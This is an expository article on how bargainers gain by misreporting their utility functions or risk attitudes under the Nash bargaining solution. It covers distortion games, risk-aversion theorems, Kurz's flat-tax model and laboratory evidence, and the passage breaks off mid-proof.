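# Misrepresenting utilities and risk attitudes in Nash bargaining

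## The Nash solution and what it reads from a utility function

Bargaining theory studies how parties divide the gains from an agreement when each would prefer a different agreement and nobody can impose terms, as when a union negotiates with an employer or a buyer haggles with a seller over a house. The best-known account of where they should settle, or will settle, is the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash introduced in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). It requires little information: what each party gets if talks fail, and each party's utility function, a numerical scale that represents its preferences and its attitude to risk. Parties can't observe each other's utility functions, so in practice somebody has to report them, and a false report can bring a better deal. Since the late 1970s, economists have worked out when lying helps, how much the liar gains and who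 loses. They have also studied two related cases, in which a party sends a representative with different preferences or its own preferences change.

### The product of the gains

A Nash bargaining problem consists of the feasible agreements and the disagreement point, meaning the utilities the parties get if they reach no agreement. With two parties, each agreement can be plotted as a pair of utilities, so the feasible agreements form a region on a graph. The Nash solution is the point in that region where the product of the two parties' gains over disagreement, (u1 − d1)(u2 − d2), is largest. Here u1 and u2 are the parties' utilities from an agreement, and d1 and d2 are their utilities at the disagreement point.

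In Nash's own example, two men, Bill and Jack, can barter but have no money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box; Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Nash made up a utility for each object to each man. In his solution, Bill gives Jack everything except the box, and Jack gives Bill everything except the hat. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Bill also kept the ball, he would gain 14 and Jack 4, which raises the sum from 17 to 18 but lowers the product to 56. The Nash solution therefore doesn't always maximize the sum of utilities. That sum would mean little here anyway, because Bill's and Jack's utilities are measured in unrelated units.

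Osborne (2018) argues in *ECO2030*, a set of lecture slides, that the disagreement point should represent what the parties get if events break off the talks, as when a rival scoops two people who are still arguing over the proceeds of an invention. A model has to treat what one of them could get by leaving to deal with somebody else differently.

Nash justified the product formula by stating conditions that a reasonable solution ought to meet and proving that only this formula meets them all. The outcome must be Pareto efficient, meaning that no feasible agreement makes one party better off without making the other worse off. It must be symmetric, meaning that if swapping the parties leaves the graph unchanged, they gain equally. It must not depend on the zero or the unit of either party's utility scale. Finally, if some agreements become impossible but the chosen one remains possible, the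 parties must still choose it.

The proof starts by rescaling utilities so that disagreement is at (0, 0) and the feasible point with the largest product is at (1, 1). No feasible point can then have utilities that add up to more than 2, because some gamble between that point and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The feasible region therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric one whose outer edge is the line u1 + u2 = 2. Symmetry and efficiency leave only (1, 1) as the solution in the larger region, and the condition about lost options makes it the solution to the original problem too. Kıbrıs (2008) notes in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that people dispute this last condition most. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky built a rival rule in 1975 by replacing it.

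### Utility as a scale for gambles

Nash took his notion of utility from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. In this sense, a party's utilities show how it ranks gambles, by their expected utility, as well as how it ranks outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 percent. Suppose the walker assigns 10 to staying dry with free hands, 5 to staying dry while carrying the umbrella, and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 for sure and leaving it is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the three outcomes are ranked in the same order, but taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4, so the walker leaves it at home.

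The altered scale changes the position of the middle outcome. On the original scale, carrying an umbrella lies halfway between the worst outcome and the best, so the walker would need at least an even chance of a dry day to leave it behind. On the altered scale it lies a third of the way up, and a one-in-three chance is enough. The actual chance of a dry day is 40 percent, which falls between these thresholds, so the walker's choice changes. Once the best and worst outcomes have their numbers, the number on any other outcome shows which gamble the party would accept in its place. A misreport, meaning a stated utility function that differs from the true one, is therefore a false claim about which gambles the party would accept.

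When the outcomes are amounts of something, the curvature of the utility function gives the same information. Wolitzky's MIT lecture *Attitudes toward Risk* defines a risk-averse party as one that always prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average, and a risk-neutral party as one that is always indifferent between them. A party is risk averse exactly when its utility function is concave, so that each equal increase adds no more utility than the one before, and risk neutral exactly when the function is a straight line. For example, suppose a party's utility is √x, where x is between 0 and 1 unit of some good. Half a unit for certain has a utility of about 0.71, while a coin toss between the whole unit and nothing has an expected utility of 0.5, the same as the utility of a sure quarter of a unit. A party with utility x would be indifferent between the coin toss and a sure half.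 One party is more risk averse than another when its utility function is a concave transformation of the other's. Among the functions x^a, a smaller exponent means more risk aversion, so at a = 1/4 the coin toss is only as good as a sure sixteenth of a unit.

### One unit, two parties

Let two parties share one divisible unit, and let both get zero if they disagree. Party 1 receives x and has utility x^a; party 2 receives 1 − x and has utility (1 − x)^b. Both exponents lie above 0 and no higher than 1, so neither party likes risk for its own sake. The Nash solution maximises x^a(1 − x)^b, and setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives

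a/x = b/(1 − x), and hence x = a/(a + b).

When a = b = 1, both parties are risk neutral and split the unit in half. When a = 1/2 and b = 1, party 1 is risk averse, party 2 is risk neutral, and party 1 gets only 1/3. Kıbrıs illustrates this case with the European Union and a candidate country negotiating a tariff between 0 and 1. The candidate wants a high tariff and has utility √t, and the resulting tariff is 1/3. If both sides have square-root utility, the tariff is 1/2.

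*Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake*, an essay from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, points out that the solution equates each party's marginal utility as a share of the utility it has gained. At x = 1/2, moving a hundredth of the unit from party 1 to party 2 lowers party 1's utility by about 1 percent and raises party 2's by 2 percent. The product rises, so the equal split cannot be the maximum. Further transfers keep raising the product until x reaches 1/3, where both percentages are 1.5. The parties' attitudes to gambles therefore determine how much each gets, even though the division involves no gamble. This is open to question as a prediction, and even more so as a standard of fairness, and the essay finds no obvious justification for it.

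Suppose party 1 tries to improve its share by claiming that its utility is 1,000√x, and so that it wants the good a thousand times more than previously thought. The product is now a thousand times larger at every possible split, so the same split maximises it. Kıbrıs doubles the European Union's utility in the case where both sides are risk neutral, and the tariff remains a half. Adding a constant fails too, because it raises the utility of disagreement by the same amount and cancels out of the gain. Since the solution doesn't depend on the units of utility, textbooks often say that it involves no comparison between persons. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's essay, it does involve one, because the condition above still sets one person's proportional gain against another's.

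So a lie works only if it changes the curvature of the utility function or the ranking of outcomes. A rule that depended only on the parties' ordinal preferences, their rankings of sure outcomes, would prevent lies about curvature from working, but the Nash solution is not such a rule. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) proves that an algorithm that learns only in which direction each party's position improves cannot recover the Nash solution, because a non-linear change to a utility function can move the solution without changing those directions. Kıbrıs recounts a 1969 result by Lloyd Shapley that, with two parties, any rule that works from the utility graph and depends only on ordinal preferences must either let one party dictate the outcome or always choose disagreement.

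The graph is also the only thing the Nash solution takes into account, and de Clippel (2009), in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, finds this troubling. He describes five negotiations that have only their graph in common. In one, two risk-neutral people divide four dollars, and the solution gives them two each. In another, one person has square-root utility and could receive as much as $16, while the other could receive at most $4. The graph is the same triangle, so the solution is the same pair of utilities, which here could mean $4 for the first person and $2 for the second. In yet another, they divide apples and bananas. De Clippel objects that conditions such as symmetry sound compelling for two similar people dividing four dollars, but much less so for the other cases with the same graph. Because the solution depends only on the graph, a party who can change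 the graph by lying about its utility function can change the agreement, even though the goods on the table stay the same.

### Four ways to redraw the graph

Bargainers could not misrepresent their utilities in Nash's original setting, because he assumed that each "has full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other". To study lying, economists drop that assumption and use a distortion game, which Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, traces to Mordecai Kurz's work on taxation. Each party reports a utility function, which may be false. A bargaining rule such as Nash's then picks an agreement as if the reports were true, and each party judges that agreement by its true utility function. The reports could go to an arbitrator, but Gómez thinks the game also fits negotiations without one, in which the parties act as if they had the utility functions they report.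 The results depend on which reports the game allows. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, admits only concave functions, which can be read as assuming everyone knows the parties are risk averse. Gómez also lets them pretend to enjoy risk and gets quite different results.

A rule is strategy-proof if an honest report is always a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the others do. Nash's rule is not strategy-proof, even when utilities take only two values. *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (2020) applies it to allocating objects by lottery, where each agent values each object at either 1 or 0, and constructs a case in which one agent raises its true utility from 1/2 to 11/20 by misreporting.

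The simplest misreport involves only risk attitude. In the one-unit example, party 1 has utility √x and gets a third if it reports this truthfully. If it pretends to be risk neutral by reporting x, the formula gives it half. Its true utility rises from about 0.58 to 0.71, equivalent to going from a 58 percent chance of the whole unit to a 71 percent chance. Party 2's share falls by a quarter, from two thirds to half.

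With a single good, a party can misreport only its attitude to risk, as Gómez observes, because everybody knows that both parties want more of the good. With several goods, a party can also misreport its ranking of outcomes. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) sets up this game for two parties dividing any number of commodities. Nash's barter example shows how a party can benefit from such a lie. Jack values Bill's book at 4 and the whip and the bat at 2 each. Suppose he claims that the book is worth only 1 to him, less than the whip or the bat. He now appears to gain little from the original exchange, and the product of the reported gains is largest if the two make the same exchange but toss a coin to decide whether Jack keeps his knife. His true expected gain rises from 5 to 6, and Bill's falls from 12 to 9.

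Delegation requires no false statement. Party 1, now the principal, sends a delegate who really is risk neutral about how much party 1 receives and who reports its own preferences honestly. The formula again yields half a unit. Because the report is true, an arbitrator with a perfect lie detector would accept it. The gap is now between the delegate's utility function, which determines the result, and the principal's, which is used to evaluate it.

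A party can also change its own values. If party 1 actually becomes risk neutral before the talks, it gets half a unit without lying or using a representative. It is then unclear whether to judge the result by the party's old utility function or its new one. In the one-unit example this hardly matters, since both rank half a unit above a third. But if the change affects what the party wants, and not only its attitude to risk, the two can disagree, and an agreement that is good by the new values may be a loss by the values that led the party to adopt them.

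## When risk aversion costs a bargainer, and when it helps

Under the Nash solution, a party with square-root utility gets a third of the unit against a risk-neutral opponent, but would get half if it were risk neutral too. Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved a general version of this in 1981. When two parties bargain over sure outcomes, replacing one of them with someone who ranks those outcomes the same way but is more risk averse makes the other party better off. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, call this one of the most frequently quoted results in the bargaining literature. The result suggests that a bargainer should pretend to be less risk averse than it is, but this advice holds only under certain assumptions. In some settings, a bargainer should pretend to be more risk averse.

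### The theorem for one good

Let party 1 receive x and have utility u(x), and let party 2 receive 1 − x and have utility v(1 − x). Set both utilities to zero at disagreement. The Nash solution then equates each party's marginal utility as a share of its utility:

u′(x)/u(x) = v′(1 − x)/v(1 − x).

Now put a more risk-averse person in party 1's place. That person's utility is w(x) = k(u(x)), where k is an increasing, strictly concave function. We can again choose the scale so that k(0) = 0. Then

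w′/w = k′(u)u′/k(u).

Since k starts at zero and flattens as it rises, its slope at any point is smaller than its average slope up to that point, so k′(u) < k(u)/u. Substituting this gives w′/w < u′/u at every x above zero. At the old division, the left side of the first condition is now smaller than the right side, so the product rises if x falls. The logarithm of the product is concave, so it has a single peak, which lies at a smaller x than before. Party 1's replacement gets less than party 1 did, and party 2 gets more. For example, when k is the square root and u(x) = x, u′/u is 1/x and w′/w is 1/(2x).

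Comparing Nash products also works with several goods, where there is no single x to move. Let (u*, v*) be the utilities at the old solution, and suppose that the new solution gave party 2 less than v*. Since the new solution is Pareto efficient, it would have to give party 1 more than u* on the old scale. But k(u)/u falls as u rises, so party 1's gain would be proportionally smaller on the new scale than on the old one. The new solution must have at least as large a product on the new scale as the old solution does, so it would have a strictly larger product on the old scale. This contradicts the fact that (u*, v*) maximized the old product, so party 2 gets at least v*. The argument requires that both solutions be sure outcomes.

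Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved the same result for Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, which gives each party the same fraction of its best possible gain. Under this rule, the risk-averse party in the example gets about 0.38 of the unit, so risk aversion still hurts it, but less than under Nash's rule.

### Fear of ruin

Robert Aumann and Mordecai Kurz, in their work on taxation in the 1970s, named the ratio u/u′ "fear of ruin". Suppose a party has x and is offered a small extra amount h in return for a small probability p of losing everything. The party is indifferent when (1 − p)u(x + h) = u(x), so for small h, p is about h × u′(x)/u(x). This makes u′/u the chance of ruin that the party will accept per unit of gain, and its inverse measures how reluctant the party is to take that risk. With half a unit in hand, a risk-neutral party would accept a chance of just under 2 percent of losing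 everything in order to gain another hundredth of a unit, while a party with square-root utility would accept just under 1 percent.

In a negotiation, ruin is a breakdown of the talks. The Nash solution is the division at which both parties would accept the same risk of a breakdown to get slightly more. At any other division, one party would accept a bigger risk than the other, and it seems natural that this party should push for more and the other give way. Frederik Zeuthen described bargaining in much this way in 1930, and John Harsanyi showed in 1956 that Zeuthen's process leads to the Nash solution.

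This explains why attitudes to gambles might matter even when the agreement involves no gamble. But Nash's model contains no probability of a breakdown, and Volij and Winter doubt that a risk outside the model can explain a result inside it. They also find it odd that attitudes to risk change the outcome when it is certain but not when it is random. If two people who both enjoy risk bargain over a dollar, the Nash solution is a coin toss for the whole dollar, however much either of them enjoys risk.

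One reply is to include the breakdown in the model. In Rasmusen's model, each party chooses how tough to be, and being tougher always raises the risk of a breakdown. In equilibrium, identical parties split the unit evenly, and a more risk-averse party gets a smaller share. The party with the bigger share has more to lose from a breakdown and so less reason to be tough, which keeps the shares from diverging.

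If fear of ruin is what weakens bargainers, their attitude to gambles between two good deals shouldn't matter much. Rausser and Simon (2016) prove something close to this in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*. The theorem still holds if party 1's replacement is more risk averse only over outcomes no better than the old solution. But a person can be more risk averse about every gamble except those that might end in breakdown, or something almost as bad, and still be the tougher bargainer against every opponent.

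For example, suppose one party has utility √x, while another has utility x up to a fifth of the unit and 0.2(1 + ln 5x) above that. The logarithmic party is more risk averse among outcomes above a fifth. It would accept a sure 0.40 in place of an even chance of 0.2 or 0.8, while the square-root party would need 0.45. Yet against a risk-neutral opponent, the logarithmic party gets about 0.38 of the unit and the square-root party only 0.33. The square root rises very steeply near zero, so the square-root party has a lot of utility to lose once it has secured a modest share. At a third of the unit, its fear of ruin is 0.67, compared with 0.50 for the logarithmic party.

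To use the theorem, a bargainer therefore has to make the other side believe that it would risk having no deal at all. Claiming to like gambles between a good deal and a very good one may not help.

### When a deal can turn out worse than no deal

Many agreements have uncertain outcomes, such as a joint venture that may lose money for both firms. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, show that risk aversion can help a bargainer in such cases, because a more risk-averse party needs better terms before it will accept an agreement that might leave it worse off than disagreement would.

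Suppose two parties bargain over lottery tickets. A party with a share p of the tickets has a probability p of receiving $16, and otherwise receives $4. If they fail to agree, each gets $9 for certain. Set the utility of $4 to 0 and that of $16 to 1, so that a share p of the tickets has an expected utility of p. On this scale $9 is worth 5/12, or about 0.42, to a risk-neutral party. It is worth 0.5 to a party with square-root utility, since √9 lies halfway between √4 and √16. Write d1 and d2 for these disagreement utilities. The product (p − d1)(1 − p − d2) is largest at

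p = (1 + d1 − d2)/2.

Two risk-neutral parties would share the tickets equally. If party 1 has square-root utility and party 2 is risk neutral, party 1 gets about 54 percent.

If disagreement pays $1 instead of $9 and everything else stays the same, the disagreement utilities are −0.25 for the risk-neutral party and −0.5 for the risk-averse one, party 1, whose share falls to 37.5 percent. No agreement can now be worse than disagreement, so the theorem applies again. If disagreement pays $4, the same as a losing ticket, both disagreement utilities are zero, and the parties split the tickets equally whatever their attitudes to risk. Roth and Rothblum work out in general when risk aversion is an advantage, a disadvantage or irrelevant in games where the result of disagreement is certain.

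In the $9 game, party 1 should exaggerate its caution. Feigning risk neutrality would cut its share of the tickets to 50 percent, which it values exactly as much as the $9 it would get without a deal. Party 2 needs at least 5/12 of the tickets to prefer a deal, so party 1 can never get more than 7/12, or about 58 percent. If party 1 claims that $9 is worth just under a 7/12 chance of the big prize, it gets nearly 7/12 of the tickets. If it claims that $9 is worth more than that, no division seems to benefit both parties, and there is no deal.

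### Separating risk from the value of money

In expected utility theory, one curve describes both how much a party values extra money and how much it dislikes risk. The theorem may therefore not be about risk. Perhaps the party with utility √x gets less because each extra dollar matters less to it than the last.

Volij and Winter separate the two by using a theory of choice that Menahem Yaari proposed in 1987, in which a party values money linearly but transforms probabilities. A sure amount x is worth x, and a probability p of getting the whole unit is worth g(p), where g is an increasing function with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. The party is risk averse if g is convex. For example, if g(p) = p², an even chance of the whole unit is worth the same as a sure quarter, as it is for the square-root party in expected utility theory.

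When both parties are risk averse, the Nash solution now gives each of them half, even if one is far more risk averse than the other. They prefer to divide the unit for certain, and the division is worth x to one and 1 − x to the other. The product x(1 − x) is largest at a half, and it doesn't contain the functions that describe their attitudes to risk. The more risk-averse party therefore gains nothing by hiding its risk aversion.

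Risk aversion starts to matter when both parties enjoy risk, which in Yaari's theory means that their functions are concave. Since both like gambles, their efficient agreements give the whole unit to one of them by lottery, and they bargain over the probability p that party 1 wins. They maximise f(p)g(1 − p), where f is party 1's function and g is party 2's. This is the one-unit problem with probabilities in place of shares. If f(p) = p^(1/4) and g(p) = √p, party 1 wins with probability 1/3. The party that likes risk more is less likely to win, so in this setting each party gains by appearing more risk averse than it is, the opposite of what one would expect from Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler's theorem.

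How much this counts against the theorem depends on whether Yaari's theory or von Neumann and Morgenstern's better describes people's preferences, which Volij and Winter don't try to settle. They chose Yaari's theory partly because it gives definite answers. They report a 1993 finding by Zvi Safra and Itzhak Zilcha that the effect can go in either direction under a broader family of alternatives to expected utility. Safra and Zilcha gave an example in which a bargainer suffers when its opponent becomes more risk averse.

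### Bargaining as a waiting game

Nash's formula leaves out how the talks proceed, which can also matter. *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model* (Osborne, 1985) is about two people who can produce one unit of output per unit of time, from time 0 to time 1, once they agree how to split it. Both begin by demanding the same share a, which is more than half, so their demands conflict. Either can give in at any moment, and then gets 1 − a of all later output while the other gets a. Neither knows how risk averse the other is.

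Waiting wastes output, so it is worthwhile only if the opponent is likely enough to give in soon. More risk-averse people need a higher chance of this. Suppose each person demands two thirds of the output, and a person's utility is the total output they receive, raised to a power. At the start, someone with the power 1/2 is willing to wait another hundredth of the period if there is at least a 1.21 percent chance that the opponent gives in during that time. Someone with the power 1/4, who is more risk-averse, needs a 1.32 percent chance. In equilibrium, more risk-averse people give in earlier.

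Osborne finds that bargainers benefit from more timid opponents if everyone comes from one pool, but are hurt by them if the two sides come from separate pools, such as workers and employers. In a single pool, when some bargainers become more risk averse, people have to give in faster for those bargainers to be willing to wait, and the bolder ones benefit. With separate pools, suppose the employers become more risk averse. The workers must then give in faster to keep employers waiting, and the more timid workers drop out sooner. The workers who remain are bolder and will hold out even if employers rarely give in, so in equilibrium the employers slow down and the workers end up worse off.

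Pretending to be bold doesn't help much either. Osborne finds that a person's payoff stays the same when more of their own pool is bold, even though opponents then think that this person is probably bold too. When people can choose between a higher and a lower opening demand, bold people are instead tempted to seem timid. If timid people made one demand and bold people the other, a bold person would do better by making the timid person's demand, because the opponent would then give in at the faster rate needed to keep a timid person waiting. So no equilibrium exists in which the opening demands reveal who is timid, at least with two types on each side and two possible demands.

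Economists disagree about the effect of risk aversion in a better-known model of the process, which Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982. Two parties take turns making offers and lose something with each delay. Roth (1986), in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, lists it among the models in which risk aversion is a disadvantage, while Osborne says that risk aversion has no effect there. They differ because they hold different things fixed. Suppose a party values x received after t rounds at 0.9^t × x, then becomes more risk averse and values it at 0.9^t × √x. This equals the square root of 0.81^t × x. The party now ranks sure payments at different dates as if each round of delay reduced their value by 19 percent instead of 10 percent. It has become less patient, which is a well-known weakness in Rubinstein's game. Osborne's comparison keeps the ranking of sure and delayed payments the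 same, and risk aversion then makes no difference because no party randomises. Under the first definition, a party that misrepresents its risk aversion in this game is in effect misrepresenting its patience.

Even on that definition, risk aversion does not always hurt a bargainer. *On Risk Aversion in the Rubinstein Bargaining Game* solves the game exactly for a wide family of utility functions and finds that risk aversion may increase a bargainer's payoff under full information and ordinary expected utility. When Volij and Winter gave the parties Yaari's preferences, they got the same results as from the Nash solution if delay made an agreement worth less, but very different results if each round carried a chance of breakdown. The two versions of the game are equivalent under expected utility.

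### What people do in the laboratory

Risk aversion is hard to observe outside a laboratory, so theories that depend on it are hard to test. Roth describes three experiments he ran on the question with Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker. They first measured each participant's attitude to risk by offering a series of choices, typically between $5 for certain and a gamble that paid either $16 or $4. Participants differed significantly even with these modest sums. The experimenters then paired relatively risk-averse participants with less risk-averse ones and had each pair bargain over lottery tickets as in the example above, with a large prize, a small prize and a third amount for failing to agree.

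Each pair played two games. In one, failing to agree paid more than the small prize, so a deal could turn out worse than no deal. In the other, it paid less. Nash's solution and the other standard models imply that the more risk-averse player should get better terms in the first game than in the second. The results went in that direction, but other factors that the models leave out had larger effects.

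The stakes may explain some of this. If players bargained over the sample gamble's amounts, with prizes of $16 and $4 and $5 for disagreement, the formula would give a player with square-root utility only about 52 percent of the tickets against a risk-neutral opponent. Roth leaves open the possibility that bigger prizes might produce a bigger effect.

The rival influence was players' knowledge of each other's prizes. In an earlier experiment by Roth and Murnighan, one player could win $20 and the other $5, and both got nothing if they lost the lottery or failed to agree. Because each player had only two possible prizes, attitudes to risk can't matter, and Nash's solution gives each player half the lottery tickets. When the $5 player didn't know the other's prize, agreements clustered around an equal split. When the $5 player knew both prizes, a second cluster appeared at 20 percent for the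 $20 player and 80 percent for the $5 player, which gives each an expected $4. The players' utility functions can't explain this shift of 30 percentage points. Describing prizes in an artificial currency did not have the same effect, even though the players' strategic positions were equivalent. Roth takes this as a sign that bargainers share a sense of which demands are credible.

With stakes like these, then, misrepresenting the prizes would probably affect the outcome more than misrepresenting one's attitude to risk, but it still might not raise the bargainer's average earnings. In the games where players weren't sure what their opponents knew, the $5 players who knew both prizes got better terms when they reached a deal, but they reached fewer deals and on average earned no more. Talks failed most often, a third of the time, when only the $5 player knew both prizes and didn't know that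 the other player lacked this information. The $20 player might honestly doubt that the opponent's prize was only $5, and the $5 player couldn't tell this doubt from a bargaining ploy.

Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl (2014), in *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant*, tested agreements that are risky for only one side. Two players negotiated a fixed payment to one of them, and the other received whatever was left of a random sum. Bearing the risk could be an advantage, as one would expect from Roth and Rothblum's argument about compensation. But less risk-averse players gained the most from it, although in theory more risk-averse players should have held out for more. Risk also made disagreement more common. One possible explanation is that less risk-averse players were more willing to hold out for high compensation, even though they needed it less.

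## Feigning risk neutrality when one good is divided

Under the Nash solution, the party that appears less risk averse gets the larger share of a divided good, so each party has a reason to understate its risk aversion. The outcome then depends on how much each can understate it. In the simplest distortion game, two parties divide one unit of a good and can therefore misreport only their attitudes to risk. Each reports an increasing, concave utility function that is zero at disagreement.

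A party's true utility function hardly affects which one it should report. Whether its true utility is x or √x, it prefers 0.4 of the unit to 0.3, so it prefers whichever report gets it the larger share.

### The best concave report

Suppose the parties report the power functions x^a and (1 − x)^b. The Nash solution then gives party 1 a share of a/(a + b), which rises with a whatever b is. If party 2 reports b = 1, reporting an exponent of 1/4, 1/2 or 1 gives party 1 a fifth, a third or a half. If party 2 reports b = 1/2, the same three reports give party 1 a third, a half or two thirds. The largest exponent that keeps the function concave is 1, so party 1 does best by claiming to be risk neutral, even if it knows nothing about party 2. The same holds for party 2, so they split the unit equally.

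The argument holds for any concave function that starts at zero, not only for power functions. For any such function, u′/u is at most 1/x, and a linear report makes it exactly 1/x. Since a higher ratio moves the Nash solution to a larger x, no concave report can bring party 1 more than a linear one. Crawford and Varian (1979) show in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* that when reports must be concave, claiming to be risk neutral is a dominant strategy, and the parties end up with half each.

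No concave report does better than a linear one, but others sometimes do equally well. For example, against a linear opponent, reporting a function that is straight up to 0.8 of the unit and flatter after that also gets the player half, because that share is below the bend.

Kıbrıs gives a small version of this game in which the European Union and the candidate country each report either a linear or a square-root utility function. Each side does better by reporting the linear one, whatever the other reports.

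The same advice holds for larger groups. If several parties with power utility functions divide the unit, each party's share is its exponent divided by the sum of all the exponents. Three parties with exponents of 1/2, 1 and 1 would get 20, 40 and 40 percent if they reported honestly, and a third each if they all claimed to be risk neutral.

### Who gains

When a party with square-root utility faces a risk-neutral opponent, it gets 1/3 of the good if both report honestly and 1/2 if both report strategically. It gains by reporting linear utility, as if it were risk-neutral. Its opponent's utility is already linear, and because reports must be concave, the opponent cannot pretend to be any less risk-averse. The more risk-averse a party is, the more it gains from strategic reporting. Against the same opponent, a party whose utility has an exponent of 1/10 would get 1/11 under honest reporting,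 but it also gets 1/2 under strategic reporting.

If two equally risk-averse parties both claim to be risk neutral, each gets half, just as they would if both were honest. But a party that is honest while the other lies gets less. For example, if both have square-root utility and one admits it while the other claims to be risk neutral, the honest party gets a third.

The lies waste nothing, because the parties always share out the whole unit. They lead to an equal split, as if the rule had ignored utility functions. This removes the feature of the Nash solution that is hardest to defend as fair, which is that people get less because they dislike gambles. But a risk-neutral party who thinks the Nash solution is fair has a legitimate complaint, because it told the truth and lost a quarter of its share.

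### Several goods with a known ranking

With several goods, a linear utility function may not represent a party's preferences. Suppose there is one unit each of two goods, and everybody knows that a party ranks bundles by the product of the two amounts, so that half a unit of each is as good as one unit of the first and a quarter of the second. The party can report any concave function that gives this ranking. The product x1x2 is not concave, because doubling both amounts quadruples it, but its square root and fourth root are concave.

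The square root is the least concave representation of this ranking, meaning that every other concave representation is a concave transformation of it. Any other representation has the form f(√(x1x2)), where f is increasing. For a bundle with amount t of each good, this equals f(t). If the representation is concave, it is concave along these bundles too, so f is concave.

Yakar Kannai showed in 1977 that reporting the least concave representation is a dominant strategy under Nash's rule. This follows from Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler's theorem, because any other report the party could make is a concave transformation of this one and would leave the other party at least as well off. Everybody knows the true rankings, so the agreement is Pareto efficient whatever the parties say about risk, and the party therefore can't gain by making another report.

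In an example from Gómez, both parties rank bundles of two goods by the product of the quantities, but party 1's true utility is the fourth root of that product and party 2's is the square root. Each party then receives equal fractions of the two goods in any efficient agreement, so the problem reduces to dividing a single good. Party 1 gets a third of everything if both report honestly and half if both report strategically.

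When the rankings differ, the parties do better than they would with an equal split of each good. Suppose party 1's true utility is x1^(3/4) × x2^(1/4) and party 2's is x1^(1/4) × x2^(3/4). Each function is the least concave one for its ranking, so neither party can gain by lying about risk. Party 1 gets three quarters of the first good and a quarter of the second, and party 2 gets the rest. Each has a utility of 0.57, compared with 0.5 from half of everything. The parties may lose these gains if they can also lie about their rankings.

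### A flat tax from linear reports

*Distortion of preferences, income distribution, and the case for a linear income tax* (Kurz, 1977) introduced the first distortion game, which covered a whole society. It used a taxation model that Kurz had developed with Robert Aumann and that Kurz and Aumann (1977) present in *Power and Taxes*. In this model, people have fixed incomes and concave utility functions for money, and they decide on taxes by majority vote. A majority can threaten to take everything the minority has. The minority can respond by destroying its own income, in effect going on strike, as Osborne (1984) explains in *Why Do Some Goods Bear Higher Taxes than Others?* Nobody carries out these threats, but they determine the compromise, which the model finds with a generalization of the Nash solution to many parties who can form coalitions.

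If everyone reports a linear utility function, this compromise gives each person the average amount that their arrival would add to what the group can secure for itself if people joined one at a time, in random order.

- While the group has less than half of the votes, it can secure nothing, because the majority outside would take whatever the group didn't destroy.
- Once the group has a majority, it can secure its own members' income, but not the income of the people outside, who would destroy it. Anyone who joins after this point therefore adds their own income. This happens half the time, so on average it is worth half of their income.
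- The person who turns the group into a majority adds all the income that the group has so far, about half of the total. Everybody is equally likely to be that person, so this chance is worth half of the average income to each.

People therefore keep half of their own income and receive half of the average income. This is a linear income tax of 50 percent that funds an equal grant to everyone. If the average income is $40,000, someone who earns $20,000 ends up with $30,000, and someone who earns $100,000 ends up with $70,000.

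It remains to show that people would report linear functions. With a single kind of income and a simple majority, Osborne's general formula reduces to

x + u(x)/u′(x) = e + c,

where e is a person's income before tax, x is what they have after it, and c is the average of u/u′ across the population. The ratio u/u′ is the person's fear of ruin. One person in a large population has no noticeable effect on c, so each wants to report the function with the smallest fear of ruin. For a concave function that starts at zero, u/u′ is at least x, and it equals x only if the function is linear up to that point. A linear report is therefore best whatever other people report.

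In this model, lies do not cancel out when everyone is equally risk averse, as they do in the two-party game. If everyone had square-root utility and said so, u/u′ would be 2x, and the formula would give a tax rate of two thirds. The person who earns $20,000 would end up with about $33,300, and the person who earns $100,000 with $60,000. When everyone feigns risk neutrality, the rate falls to 50 percent, so people with above-average incomes gain and people with below-average incomes lose.

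This is the lowest rate the model can produce. Miyakawa (2003) notes in *A Noncooperative Foundation of Progressive Taxation* that the marginal rate in Kurz and Aumann's model always lies between 50 and 100 percent, and that the tax can be progressive, regressive or neutral. Linear reports make the rate the same for everyone. The 50 percent figure comes from the assumptions about threats. Osborne finds that rates fall if expropriation takes a larger majority. With linear reports and a two-thirds majority, the calculation above gives one third. Osborne also adds land, which its owners can't destroy. The tax on land is then higher than the tax on labor, and the rate on labor may be below 50 percent.

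### Pretending to enjoy risk

All of these results require the parties to report concave utility functions. Gómez drops this requirement because he sees no reason why a party willing to lie about its utility function should stop at risk neutrality. An arbitrator could reject a claim to enjoy risk, but two people negotiating on their own have nobody to enforce the requirement.

To study what happens without the restriction, Gómez uses a property of the Nash solution that he calls midpoint dominance, whose importance for distortion games Sobel was the first to see. It is the midpoint guarantee: each party gets at least half of its best possible gain, measured by its own report. To prove it, set both disagreement utilities to zero and let party 1's best possible utility be 1. Suppose the Nash solution gives the parties v and w. They could instead agree to a gamble that gives party 1 its best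 outcome with a small probability t and otherwise leaves the agreement as it is. Even if party 2 gets nothing when party 1 wins, the product of the utilities becomes

(v + t(1 − v)) × w(1 − t).

For small t, this is larger than vw by about t × w(1 − 2v). If v were less than a half, the gamble would have a larger product than the Nash solution, which is impossible.

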